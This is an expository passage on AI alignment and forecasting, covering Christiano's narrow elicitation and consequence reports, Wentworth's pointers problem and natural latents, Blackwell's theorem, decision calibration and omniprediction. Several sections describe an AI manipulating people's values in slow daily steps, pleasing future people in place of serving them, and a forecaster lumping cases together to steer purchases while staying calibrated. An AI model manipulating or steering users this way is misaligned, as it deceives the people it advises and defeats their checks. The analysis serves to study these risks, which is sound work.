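Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a gap in narrow elicitation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People expect no explanation beyond chance, so "randomness" is an acceptable explanation even if tiny machines in Bob's brain produced the 7. It would be different if she asked him for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain made him say "Paris," because people would wrongly think he said it because he had learned it in school.

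Narrow elicitation therefore catches interference with things that people can explain, but not with things they attribute to chance. It cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. For example, a virus might alter someone's behavior so slightly that they notice nothing, but change what they care about over the years. A day after infection, they can tell that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but not that their values have started to change.

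The report relies heavily on this kind of daily check. Christiano and colleagues suggest this approach instead of asking an AI how good the far future will be, since the answer might depend on concepts that people lack. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, using questions they understand, such as whether one of them missed a meal. The person picks the version they would most trust to decide. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The last members of the chain know enough to judge the far future, and the AI acts on its prediction of what they would want. In practice the AI would keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they had made up their minds, so it would not need to predict their decisions in detail.

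Small mistakes could send the chain off course. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a reasonable risk, because people who grow up without AI also depend on each day's self to shape the next. But deliberate manipulation is worse than ordinary error. Over ten years, or about 3,650 daily steps, random errors of equal size would partly cancel, typically leaving a drift about 60 times the size of one error (the square root of 3,650). An adversary who pushed the person the same distance in the same direction every day would cause a drift 3,650 times that size.

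A consequence report has this gap too, and including people's future satisfaction, a natural outcome to report, makes it wider. If the report forecasts how satisfied people will be with an option in ten years, an option that slowly changes their standards can score very well. The forecast may still be accurate, because they really will be satisfied.

### Averaging over futures that look equally good

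Christiano and colleagues have a tentative reply based on the idea that manipulation is rare unless someone aims at it. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second ad for a particular viewer. Five years later, the viewer devotes their time to making paperclips, sincerely approves, and can find nothing wrong with the reasoning that led them there. But before seeing the ad, the viewer had no strong preference between it and many others, and in almost all the futures where they see a different ad, they think the paperclip outcome is bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI rely on the average verdict across futures that look equally good today.

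Suppose there are 1,000 such ads, and the viewer would rate a world full of paperclips at 100 after seeing the marketer's ad but at −50 after seeing any of the others. The viewer's actual future self rates that world at 100, but the average rating across all the ads is (100 − 999 × 50) / 1,000, or about −50. The AI can calculate this average without knowing how the marketer's ad works or even that it is manipulative.

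The average is only as reliable as the set of futures it is taken over. If marketers with the same aim had written 600 of the 1,000 ads, the average would be (600 × 100 − 400 × 50) / 1,000 = 40, and the paperclip world would look attractive. Somebody has to decide which futures to include, and the condition that they "look equally good" depends on the same human categories that missed the manipulation.

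Sometimes people's judgment is more reliable in an unusual future than in most others. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can think straight only in air of a certain composition, and that in any other air they lose their minds too slowly for an observer to notice. Averaging people's judgments over all possible atmospheres would then favor the deluded ones. They propose presuming that the average is right unless there is a good argument against it, for example that one situation is closest to the conditions in which humans have lived until now. They do not want the AI to trust whatever would happen by default, because the default may include a manipulator.

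That remedy does not cover every case. A slaveholder might turn against slavery after reading one particular pamphlet out of a thousand. Averaging over the thousand versions of this person, each of whom read a different pamphlet, gives little weight to the one who is right about slavery. Closeness to humanity's historical environment gives no reason to favor that version, since reading one pamphlet is no closer to it than reading another. Averaging therefore discounts a rare insight just as it discounts a rare manipulation. It might help to ask whether the change of mind would survive the best arguments against it. People understand that question, but answering it requires judging the quality of their reasoning, which averaging was supposed to make unnecessary.

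To protect people from an outside manipulator, the AI must also estimate what they would have concluded if the manipulator had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it is very unclear whether anyone can ask an AI such counterfactual questions, even one that answers all narrow questions honestly. If the manipulator is more capable than the AI, the AI may only be able to reason in general terms that someone is probably trying to manipulate people.

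The AI might find it easier to please future people than to serve them well. Christiano and colleagues guard against this by having people in one possible future judge another, so that winning over the people in a future does not improve that future's score.

They present all this as a best guess that needs much more work, and no adviser could carry it out today. But a consequence report could still include the basic comparison: "You will probably be happy with this option in ten years, but in most futures that look just as good to you now, you would dislike where it leads." A reader would then have good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing anything about the mechanism.

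### Caring about things that nobody observes

Christiano's phrase "consequences we do understand" covers both what people will see and things they have a word for but will never witness. Wentworth (2020) shows why this matters in *The Pointers Problem*, using the example of an AI that tries to find out what someone wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person does not notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. Occasionally a picture does show mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

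According to Wentworth, human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world. People infer these hidden features from what they observe, but they care about the features themselves. For example, they want others to be happy, and someone who smiles may not be. They also care whether strangers they will never meet are happy, though they can never check. A complete description of every molecule would not be enough for the AI to identify these features, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

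The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to these hidden features. Sometimes nothing does. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, for example, an AI cannot learn from any fact about the world whether the ghosts are happy. According to Wentworth, an AI that uses the human model may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the things people value may not be defined in it. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures does not solve the problem, because they cannot work out all the effects of those actions. Some actions may not even fit into their picture of the world, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

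This limits checkable predictions, which seemed the safest form of consequence report. People can check them because they concern observations, but an AI could predict every smile correctly even if the people smiling were miserable. Christiano's argument depends on reports of whether people are happy, free and safe, and to give those, the AI must have a sound translation map for those words. Consequence reporting shrinks the translation problem, because the AI needs a map for a limited number of outcome categories rather than for every hypothesis it uses, but the hard part of the problem may lie in those categories.

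### Learning values from people who are mistaken

People's ratings can reveal how they value hidden features even if they are wrong about the facts, provided that the AI keeps track of what they believe. Suppose people rate two farming plans. They value a full harvest at h points and a clean river at r points, and the AI knows neither number. They expect a full harvest from both plans. They think that the river has a 50% chance of staying clean under plan A and a 90% chance under plan B, and they rate the plans at 80 and 96. The AI can write

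h + 0.5r = 80

h + 0.9r = 96

and work out that r = 40 and h = 60.

Now suppose people have the plans backward, and A actually keeps the river clean while B pollutes it. An AI that treated the ratings as judgments of the actual results would write h + r = 80 for plan A and h = 96 for plan B. It would then infer r = −16, which means people would rather have a dirty river. The ratings are the same in both calculations, but the AI gets the right answer only if it interprets them based on what people believed when they gave them.

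For this method to work, the AI must know those beliefs accurately. If it thought people gave the river an 80% chance under plan B when they actually gave it 90%, it would calculate r as about 53. The beliefs must also vary between plans. If people gave the river the same chance under every plan, the AI could not learn anything about r by comparing their ratings. This would be a serious problem if some of the AI's options actually polluted the river, but not if they all left it in the same state.

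The extreme case is a feature people have no concept of, such as some property of the soil. They have no beliefs about it, so it never affects their ratings. The AI therefore can't learn from any number of ratings how much they would mind it, even though feedback can correct for their false beliefs about something familiar, such as a river.

### When two models must share a concept

Even when people have a concept, the AI's model may contain nothing that matches it. Two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything observable and still have entirely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a translation must still exist.

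They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities for two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, and their variables may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. She wants this to hold whatever variable Bob uses, as long as it fully explains the connection.

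She gets the guarantee if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions. Mediation means that once you know Λ, neither observable tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either observable alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Once you know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about the motion of those in the other, so mediation nearly holds too. If people think about the gas in terms of temperature, and an AI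 makes the same predictions with a stranger concept that explains the connection between the regions equally well, the temperature can be calculated from the AI's concept.

In outline, the proof is that Alice's variable can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information the two share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. Her guarantee also requires this redundancy. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since each accounts for everything the two share. Alice's variable must be a function of his in both cases, so each observable must determine it.

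The conditions do not have to hold exactly. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Both batches nearly always have the same majority side, unless the coin is close to fair. If Carol knows the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can translate "the majority side" with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

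There may be no natural latent. The two observables must each reveal some shared fact and have no other connection. If you heat the gas at one end, a measurement there no longer gives the temperature elsewhere, so redundancy fails. The heights of two sisters are also related, but no single fact both explains their similarity and can be read from each height alone.

The guarantee also fails if the agents make different predictions about the two observables, or if one agent's concepts do not explain the connection. Both are likely when an AI knows much more than its users. In the dry town, the adviser expects certain households to fall sick together because they share a well, while the townspeople may attribute the cluster to bad luck.

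The theorem also applies with the AI in Alice's place. If one of the AI's hypotheses were a natural latent over things that people predict equally well and can explain, it would be a function of people's own concepts, and they could in principle express it. At least one of these conditions must therefore fail for any illegible hypothesis, so the theorem cannot help anyone put such a hypothesis into words.

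It offers more help with outcome categories. A death leaves many separate traces, such as a grave, an entry in a register and an empty house, and any one of them may be enough to establish it. A stranger's happiness leaves fewer clear traces, and slow manipulation may leave hardly any. A translation is most secure for outcomes that people could easily have checked. Even where a translation exists, someone has to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell note that working out which words refer to which natural latents is hard.

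They are fairly optimistic about how often concepts match in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the likely meanings. Researchers have found human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and different networks seem to learn similar internal representations.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers what would follow if this optimism were wrong. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's model, the AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what they meant. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "human" and might replace people with something that fit it better. Wentworth assigns perhaps 10–20% probability to the view he ascribes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI concepts will be fundamentally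 alien where it matters.

Yudkowsky replied in the post's comments that he expects an advanced AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in it. He expects less overlap in concepts of what one can do, and much less in concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup, such as "easy to understand", which an AI that never experiences effort may lack. He puts human values in this last group. Another commenter objected that an AI has to predict people, and that a concept of what they value makes this much easier, whether or not the AI shares those values.

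The objection may be good enough for consequence reports, since the AI only has to forecast how people would judge an outcome, not judge it the same way itself. But if Yudkowsky is right about the distinction he draws, "deaths by autumn" and "size of the harvest" will translate well, and "free to think things through in the way we want" may not. That would be a problem for Christiano's argument, which depends most on this last category because it is supposed to catch everything the others miss.

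### Doing without unobservable terms

Philosophers of science discussed a similar proposal in the 1950s, which was to drop a scientific theory's terms for unobservable things, such as "electron," and keep only what the theory implies about observations. The logician William Craig had proved in 1953 that any formal theory whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list has a replacement that uses only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. Carl Hempel discussed this result in 1958 in connection with what he called the "theoretician's dilemma," the argument that science can do without theoretical terms whether or not they succeed in connecting observations with one another.

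Craig's replacement theory is less useful than it sounds. His procedure builds it by going through the consequences of the original theory, so nobody can write it down without having the original first. Similarly, the AI cannot calculate a consequence report without its hypotheses.

Hempel argued that scientists still need theoretical terms, because they also use them to reason from incomplete evidence. A doctor who has the concept of infection can infer from three sick people who drank at one well that the well is probably contaminated, and then guess that boiling the water will help. Three cases do not logically imply either conclusion, and Craig's replacement preserves only what follows logically. A consequence report avoids some of this difficulty because the AI has already weighed the evidence and can report how likely boiling is to help, but only if somebody has thought to list boiling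 as an option.

Neither Craig's theorem nor a report confined to observations can help people find out whether the strangers in Wentworth's argument are happy. From the outside, "happy" behaves like a theoretical term that people use to explain smiles, laughter and a good night's sleep. A replacement theory could leave out the word and still predict every smile correctly, but it would then contain no claim about whether the strangers are happy.

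## How much a report tailored to one decision leaves out

Even if people had a word for every outcome they cared about, an adviser would still have to decide how much to report. It could give the probability of each outcome, a score for each option, or just name the best option. A shorter report is more likely to leave out something that another person needs for a different decision.

### From credences down to a recommendation

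The table lists four reports an AI could give about the microbe in the farming example, from the most informative to the least.

| Report | In the microbe example | How to get it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Credences over all hypotheses, with the forecasts each one implies | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a 90%, 50% and 90% chance that a treated crop thrives | |
| Outcome probabilities for each option | 78% if the farmers deploy, 60% if they hold back | Average the forecasts |
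| Expected utilities | 78 and 60 | Multiply by the utilities and add up |
| Recommendation | "Deploy" | Pick the highest score |

Nobody can reverse these steps. Credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would also give 78%, although hypothesis 3 would then be six times as likely. A score of 78 could mean a 78% chance of a thriving crop and a 22% chance of a failed one, or a 56% chance of a thriving crop and a 44% chance of a middling one worth 50. If there were only two possible outcomes and the farmer knew the value of each, he or she could calculate the probability from the score, but a third outcome prevents this. Recommendations such as "deploy" and "close the well" don't show how close the scores were.

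### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. He called a source an "experiment," meaning anything that produces signals with known probabilities in each state of the world, such as a blood test or an adviser's report. Experiment B is a "garbling" of experiment A if someone who has only A's signal could produce B's by following a rule or rolling dice. For example, "frost is likely" is a garbling of "the chance of frost is 80%."

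*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

1. The second experiment is a garbling of the first.
2. Any strategy that is possible with the second is also possible with the first.
3. Everyone who maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the first, whatever their decision, values and prior beliefs.

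Each report in the table is a garbling of the one above it, so an ideal reasoner never does worse with a report from higher up. If the lower report can't be used to reproduce the higher one's signals with the right frequencies in every state, the higher report is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this with a geometric argument that finds utilities for such a decision. So a report that drops information about the state may serve one decision perfectly but will be worse than the fuller report for some other decision.

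How much a tailored report leaves out depends on what counts as a state. If the only states are "the crop thrives" and "the crop fails," an ideal reasoner with no other evidence needs only the probabilities of those two. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu et al., 2025) makes the general point that no signal about a state is more informative than its probability given all the evidence. If the states also include what happens to the soil, the credences contain information that the crop forecast lacks.

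The theorem also assumes a reader who knows how every signal relates to every state. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the theorem to explanations of AI predictions. An explanation that a computer derives from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. By the same argument, a consequence report adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the credences, and is useful only because people cannot use those credences.

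Blackwell's ranking applies to simplifying a report after the AI has worked it out, but it may not apply to simplifying the states that go into the report. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, constructed a case where a source with coarse-grained inputs gives higher expected utility, for a particular decision, than the same source with its original inputs. So we can't assume that an adviser with a coarser picture of the world is worse for every purpose.

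### One frost forecast and two growers

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to work out what forecasts are worth to the people who act on them. Suppose Ana and Ben each own an orchard and would each lose 6,000 in a frost. Protecting the trees for a night always works, and it costs Ana 1,000 and Ben 2,400.

If the risk of frost is 25%, going without protection costs 0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500 on average. Ana should therefore pay for protection, and Ben should not. In general, someone who faces a loss L and can prevent it at a cost C should do so when the probability p satisfies

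p > C / L

Ana's threshold is 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%, and Ben's is 2,400 / 6,000, or 40%. At a probability of 25%, Ana should protect her trees and Ben should not, so both can use the probability, but a single recommendation would be bad advice for one of them.

Ben might still learn something from advice meant for Ana. Suppose the risk is 10% on a third of nights, 25% on another third and 60% on the rest. Ana's adviser recommends protection on the 25% and 60% nights. If Ben knows this, he can work out that the average risk on those nights is 42.5%, which is above his threshold. The table gives the average cost per night when each grower makes the best use of the information available.

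| Information | Ana's cost | Ben's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Recommendations made for Ana | 867 | 1,800 |
| Recommendations made for Ben | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Probability of frost | 867 | 1,500 |

Listening to Ana's adviser saves Ben 100 a night, but knowing the probabilities would save him 400. Ben's adviser doesn't help Ana. The average risk on the nights when he advises against protection is 17.5%, just above her threshold, so she protects her trees every night, as she would without advice. If she obeyed him, she would pay 1,033 a night, more than if she ignored him.

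Neither set of recommendations is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem neither is at least as good as the other for every decision-maker. The probabilities are at least as good as either set for every decision-maker.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses the cost-loss model to explore how the benefit of the same forecasts varies between users. Users' thresholds for acting can also depend on things other than money. Rodwell (2020) lists a threshold of 0% for someone who loves being on beaches whatever the weather, and asks whether satisfaction, regret and thrill can all be reduced to a ratio of cost to loss. Stephenson (2025) derives the variance of a user's total loss as well as its average. A grower who could be ruined by one bad season would need to know the variance too.

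The rule describes what growers should do. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, also account for the chance that a user complies with a warning. If Ana followed only half of the warnings she received when the risk was 25%, those nights would cost her 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,500 = 1,250 on average instead of 1,000.

### Forecasts that a class of users can trust

Probabilities serve both growers only if they are accurate enough, and making them accurate for every possible user takes a lot of data. A forecast with many possible outcomes is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Forecasts are fully calibrated if, among all the cases given the same list, each outcome occurs exactly as often as its listed probability. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and so can the amount of data needed to check them.

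Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a middle course called decision calibration, which ignores errors in a forecast unless they could affect a decision. It applies to a chosen class of users, each with a loss function ℓ that assigns a cost to every combination of outcome and action. The forecasts are decision calibrated for that class if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

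Here X is the evidence in a case, p̂(X) is the forecast, and δ is a rule for turning forecasts into actions. Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, Y is the real outcome, and E is the average over all cases. The left side is the loss users would expect if they trusted the forecasts, and the right side is the loss they actually incur. The two sides must be equal for every loss function in the class, paired with every rule that would be best for some loss function in the class.

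Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of frost on half of the nights and 30% on the other half, but frost follows 30% of the "20%" forecasts and 20% of the "30%" forecasts. Ana protects her trees on all of these nights and Ben on none. On average, each pays what they expected, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for the two of them. Now Cleo, who can protect her trees for 1,500 and has a threshold of 25%, starts using the forecasts. She protects on the "30%" nights and expects to pay (1,500 + 0.2 × 6,000) / 2 = 1,350 a night. She actually pays (1,500 + 0.3 × 6,000) / 2 = 1,650, so the forecasts are not decision calibrated for any class that includes her.

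Users in the class get two guarantees. The first is the equation itself, and the second is that they cannot do better by switching to a rule that suits another member of the class. Taking the forecast at face value gives the lowest expected loss, on the left side, and because the two sides are equal for all of these rules, it also gives the lowest actual loss. In the case of full calibration, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves a related result for cautious users. If they know only that the forecasts are decision calibrated for their problem, taking the forecasts at face value protects them best against the worst case.

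Less data is needed because most people choose among a limited number of actions. (*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) uses the same idea in a weaker ranking of experiments for people with at most k options.) To cover all users with K actions, Zhao and colleagues need an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. Their algorithm searches for the division of forecasts among K actions with the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each group to correct its average error, and repeats.

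A test of the method used images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat, and its actual losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the actual and predicted losses almost matched. The method also narrowed the gap for 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, in about five rounds of correction. It slightly improved the accuracy of the diagnoses as well.

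Decision calibration can require a lot of computation even when it requires little data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, though it considers only the case of two actions. In practice, Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by replacing the sharp boundaries between actions with gradual ones. This lets a computer search for errors by making small improvements, although the search may miss the worst error.

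Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for a single user with K actions, decision-calibrated forecasts can be reduced to at most K different ones that are fully calibrated and lead to the same choices. Ben, for instance, needs only "17.5%, don't protect" and "60%, protect." A report made for one user can therefore be little more than a recommendation with a calibrated probability attached. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) emphasizes that reliable estimates let users recognize when even their best option is poor.

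### One forecaster for many users

Always quoting the long-run average satisfies decision calibration, just as it satisfies ordinary calibration, so users also need some assurance that the forecasts make good use of the evidence. Omniprediction, which *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced, provides it. A developer trains one forecaster, and users with different loss functions each turn its forecasts into actions. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes given by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, the forecaster p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in a class,

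E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ minₕ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

The function k picks the action that would minimize ℓ if the forecast were correct. On the right, h ranges over a fixed set of rival rules that map the evidence x directly to an action. So every user does as well, to within ε, as they would with the rival rule that suits them best. The long-run average fails this test whenever a rival rule makes good use of the evidence.

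A forecaster that knew the true probabilities would be an omnipredictor for every class, but an omnipredictor is hard to learn from limited data. The first method needed a lot of data. It used multicalibration, which means calibration overall and within many overlapping groups of cases. A later method needed data in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplied the data by 1,024. Training for a single loss function needs data in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error multiplies the data by only four. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the data needed for an omnipredictor to nearly this level for a very broad class of losses. Their method assumes a procedure that can find the best rival rule for a given set of data, and running that procedure may take a lot of computation.

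This result means that a developer may need hardly more data to serve many users than to serve one, and the users don't have to tell the developer what they value.

### The price of trusting a flawed forecast

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so users want to know how much they could lose by trusting them. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed a measure of this in 2024, the calibration decision loss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines it as the most a user could gain in average payoff by reinterpreting the forecasts in the best possible way instead of taking them at face value, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

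If Cleo reinterpreted the forecasts as well as possible, she would protect her trees on the "20%" nights and not on the "30%" nights, which would cost her 1,350 instead of 1,650. The 300 she would save is 5% of the 6,000 at stake, so the calibration decision loss of those forecasts is at least 0.05.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies. If it is e, the calibration decision loss lies between e² and 2e, so an average gap of 10 percentage points could mean a loss from 0.01 to 0.2. In the worst case, a forecaster always gives 50% for something that happens 60% of the time, and someone betting at even odds might pick the wrong side every time and win 40% of bets instead of 60%. If the forecasts are instead spread evenly over the whole range and each is 10 points too high, they mislead a given user only when the probability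 at which that user would change their decision falls between the forecast and the truth, and the loss is about 0.01.

Expected calibration error can also jump when forecasts improve. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, half of the cases always turn out "yes" and half always "no." A forecaster who gives 50% for all of them has an error of zero. Changing the forecasts to 51% for the first kind and 49% for the second brings both closer to the truth, but the error rises to 0.49. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that omniprediction does not have this problem, because an omnipredictor always remains one when its forecasts move toward the true probabilities.

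Users would most like to know the calibration decision loss, but no finite number of past cases is enough to estimate it in general. Each forecast may be a slightly different number that appears only once, and the best reinterpretation can treat every number separately. Gopalan and colleagues therefore limit which reinterpretations count. The loss becomes measurable when they allow only reinterpretations that never treat a higher forecast as a lower risk, though requiring only smoothness does not help.

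Under that restriction, Cleo may no longer swap the two forecasts. The best she can do is treat them alike and pay 1,500, so the measured loss falls from 300 to 150. A standard repair called "pool adjacent violators" would merge the two forecasts into a single one of 25%, because the frequencies run in the wrong order. Cleo would then expect to pay 1,500 and would pay that amount. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this old method does nearly as well for all users at once as the best permitted reinterpretation does for each one.

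### Steering people with calibrated forecasts

Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can differ in how useful they are, and users may disagree about which is better. If each recommendation in the frost example comes with its average risk, Ana's adviser forecasts 10% or 42.5%, and Ben's forecasts 17.5% or 60%. All four numbers are calibrated, but each of them is better off with their own adviser.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measure the difference between two forecasters by the largest advantage one offers over the other across all decisions of a standard size. In one of their examples, it rains on half of all days. The first forecaster always gives 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days, always correctly, and on the remaining days gives 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. Although the second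 forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, it is at least as good as the first for every decision-maker.

A forecaster can influence its users' decisions by choosing which cases to lump together. Suppose Ben's forecaster also sells frost protection. If it reports 10%, 25% and 60% separately, Ben buys protection on a third of nights. If it reports 42.5% on both the 25% and the 60% nights, he buys it on two-thirds of nights, and his average cost, including frost losses, rises from 1,500 to 1,800. Frost follows 42.5% of those forecasts, so he could check their calibration for years and find nothing wrong.

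A forecaster allowed a small calibration error could add about 37% of the 10% nights to the group and report 40% for all of them, although the true rate would be about 37.5%. The expected calibration error would be only 2 percentage points, but Ben would now buy on 79% of nights if he buys when the forecast is exactly at his threshold.

*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out the best strategy for such a forecaster when users take its forecasts at face value and its calibration error must stay within a budget. If the forecaster's gain depends only on the forecast it gives, the best strategy is to make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low, and to keep those in the middle calibrated. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for finding the best forecasts under common measures of error, so an AI would have little trouble computing them.

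Consequence reports leave out the reasoning, so a town that hears "35 deaths if the well stays open" cannot tell whether the forecast averages over situations that the adviser could have told apart. Asking for separate forecasts for different circumstances would help, but the townspeople can only ask about circumstances they can describe.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

People who can trust a forecast when it is their only evidence may not be able to trust it when they have more. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient remotely with help from an AI that has studied the patient's photograph. If the doctor has no other information, they can safely act on calibrated probabilities. But doctors often have other information, such as an impression of the patient's attitude, and the AI's forecasts are calibrated only with respect to the evidence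 it had.

The same thing can happen to Ben. Suppose that on half of the nights with a 25% forecast, he notices a stillness in the air that the AI cannot detect. The risk is 45% on those nights and 5% on the others. If he trusts the forecast, he never protects his trees and loses an average of 1,500 a night. If he knew what the stillness meant, he would protect them only on the still nights, and his average cost would be (2,400 + 0.05 × 6,000) / 2 = 1,350 a night. Relying on the forecast alone therefore costs him an average of 150 a night, even though the forecast is calibrated.

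To combine his clue with the forecast, Ben needs to know whether the AI has already accounted for it in some other form. If the AI's instruments detect the conditions that cause the stillness, adjusting the forecast would count the same evidence twice.

By leaving out the hypotheses, a consequence report loses information about how new evidence should change its forecast. In the microbe example, a clue that ruled out hypothesis 2 would raise the chance of a thriving crop from 78% to 90%, while one that ruled out hypothesis 1 would lower it to 60%. A farmer who has only the 78% figure cannot tell which way to adjust it. The credences would not help either, since only the AI can identify which illegible hypothesis a clue counts against.

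As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues describe a forecast calibrated given both the person's own prediction and the AI's. For example, among cases in which the doctor predicts 60% and the AI predicts 25%, the combined forecast should equal the share in which the disease is present. This requires records of both predictions in many past cases. An AI without such records could ask what the person has noticed, or report how particular observations would change its forecast: "78%, but 60% if the leaves have turned yellow." For the second option, it would have to guess which clues people might come across.

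### A fixed list of outcomes

All these guarantees assume that someone has already fixed the list of outcome categories. An omnipredictor can serve a vast range of users who value the listed outcomes differently, but each user's loss can depend only on the listed outcome and the action. Zhao and colleagues state that a loss may not depend directly on any other feature of the case.

The farmers who would hate the change in their soil do not fit this description, because no loss function defined only over whether the crop "thrives" or "fails" can represent their values. More accurate crop forecasts would not change this.

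The theory also usually assumes that the user's choice does not affect the outcome, just as protecting an orchard does not affect the frost. For the microbe, the AI would need one forecast for the treated crop and another for the untreated crop, and farmers would see only one of the two outcomes on any given field.

A longer list would help, but it soon becomes unwieldy. Each yes-or-no detail doubles the number of categories, so adding ten details to a single outcome produces 1,024. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on photographs in 1,000 categories, where it still helped, but less, and was more likely to overfit by correcting for accidents of the sample. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) points out that several of the weaker guarantees that are easier to obtain rely on outcomes with few dimensions or on special structure in the decision. Someone would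 also have to know which ten details to add before collecting the data.

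## Who chooses the options, the outcomes and the thresholds

Even a perfect forecaster can only forecast the outcomes on its list. Whoever writes that list also decides which options to compare, how to group their results, how far ahead to follow them, and which results are too unlikely or too minor to mention. Any of these choices can change which option looks best without making any forecast less accurate.

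Changing the time horizon alone can change which option leads to fewer deaths. Suppose the dry town can close its well or dig a deeper one. Closing the well kills 10 people every year. Digging takes most of the summer, and people keep drinking from the old well until it's finished, so 25 people die in the first year and one in each later year.

| Deaths counted up to | Close the well | Dig a deeper well |
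|---|---|---|
| The first autumn | 10 | 25 |
| The second autumn | 20 | 26 |
| The third autumn | 30 | 27 |
| The tenth autumn | 100 | 34 |

A report that stops at the first or second autumn favors closing the well, and one that runs to the third or later favors digging. Both reports come from the same model, and a town that kept records would find both accurate.

A threshold for mentioning results can have the same effect. In the farming district, there was a 9% chance that the treated crop would thrive in changed soil. That was enough to make holding back the better choice, but a report that included only results with at least a 10% chance would have left that result out. The list of options matters too. Closing the well is the better of the town's two original options, but a poor choice once somebody adds boiling the water as a third option.

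### Rudner's threshold and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can give advice without making value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists required for the first atomic bomb, and why they thought it was high enough.

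Setting an AI's threshold for mentioning a result requires the same kind of judgment. The AI can leave out a 9% chance that the crop will be slightly paler, but not a 9% chance that the soil will be ruined.

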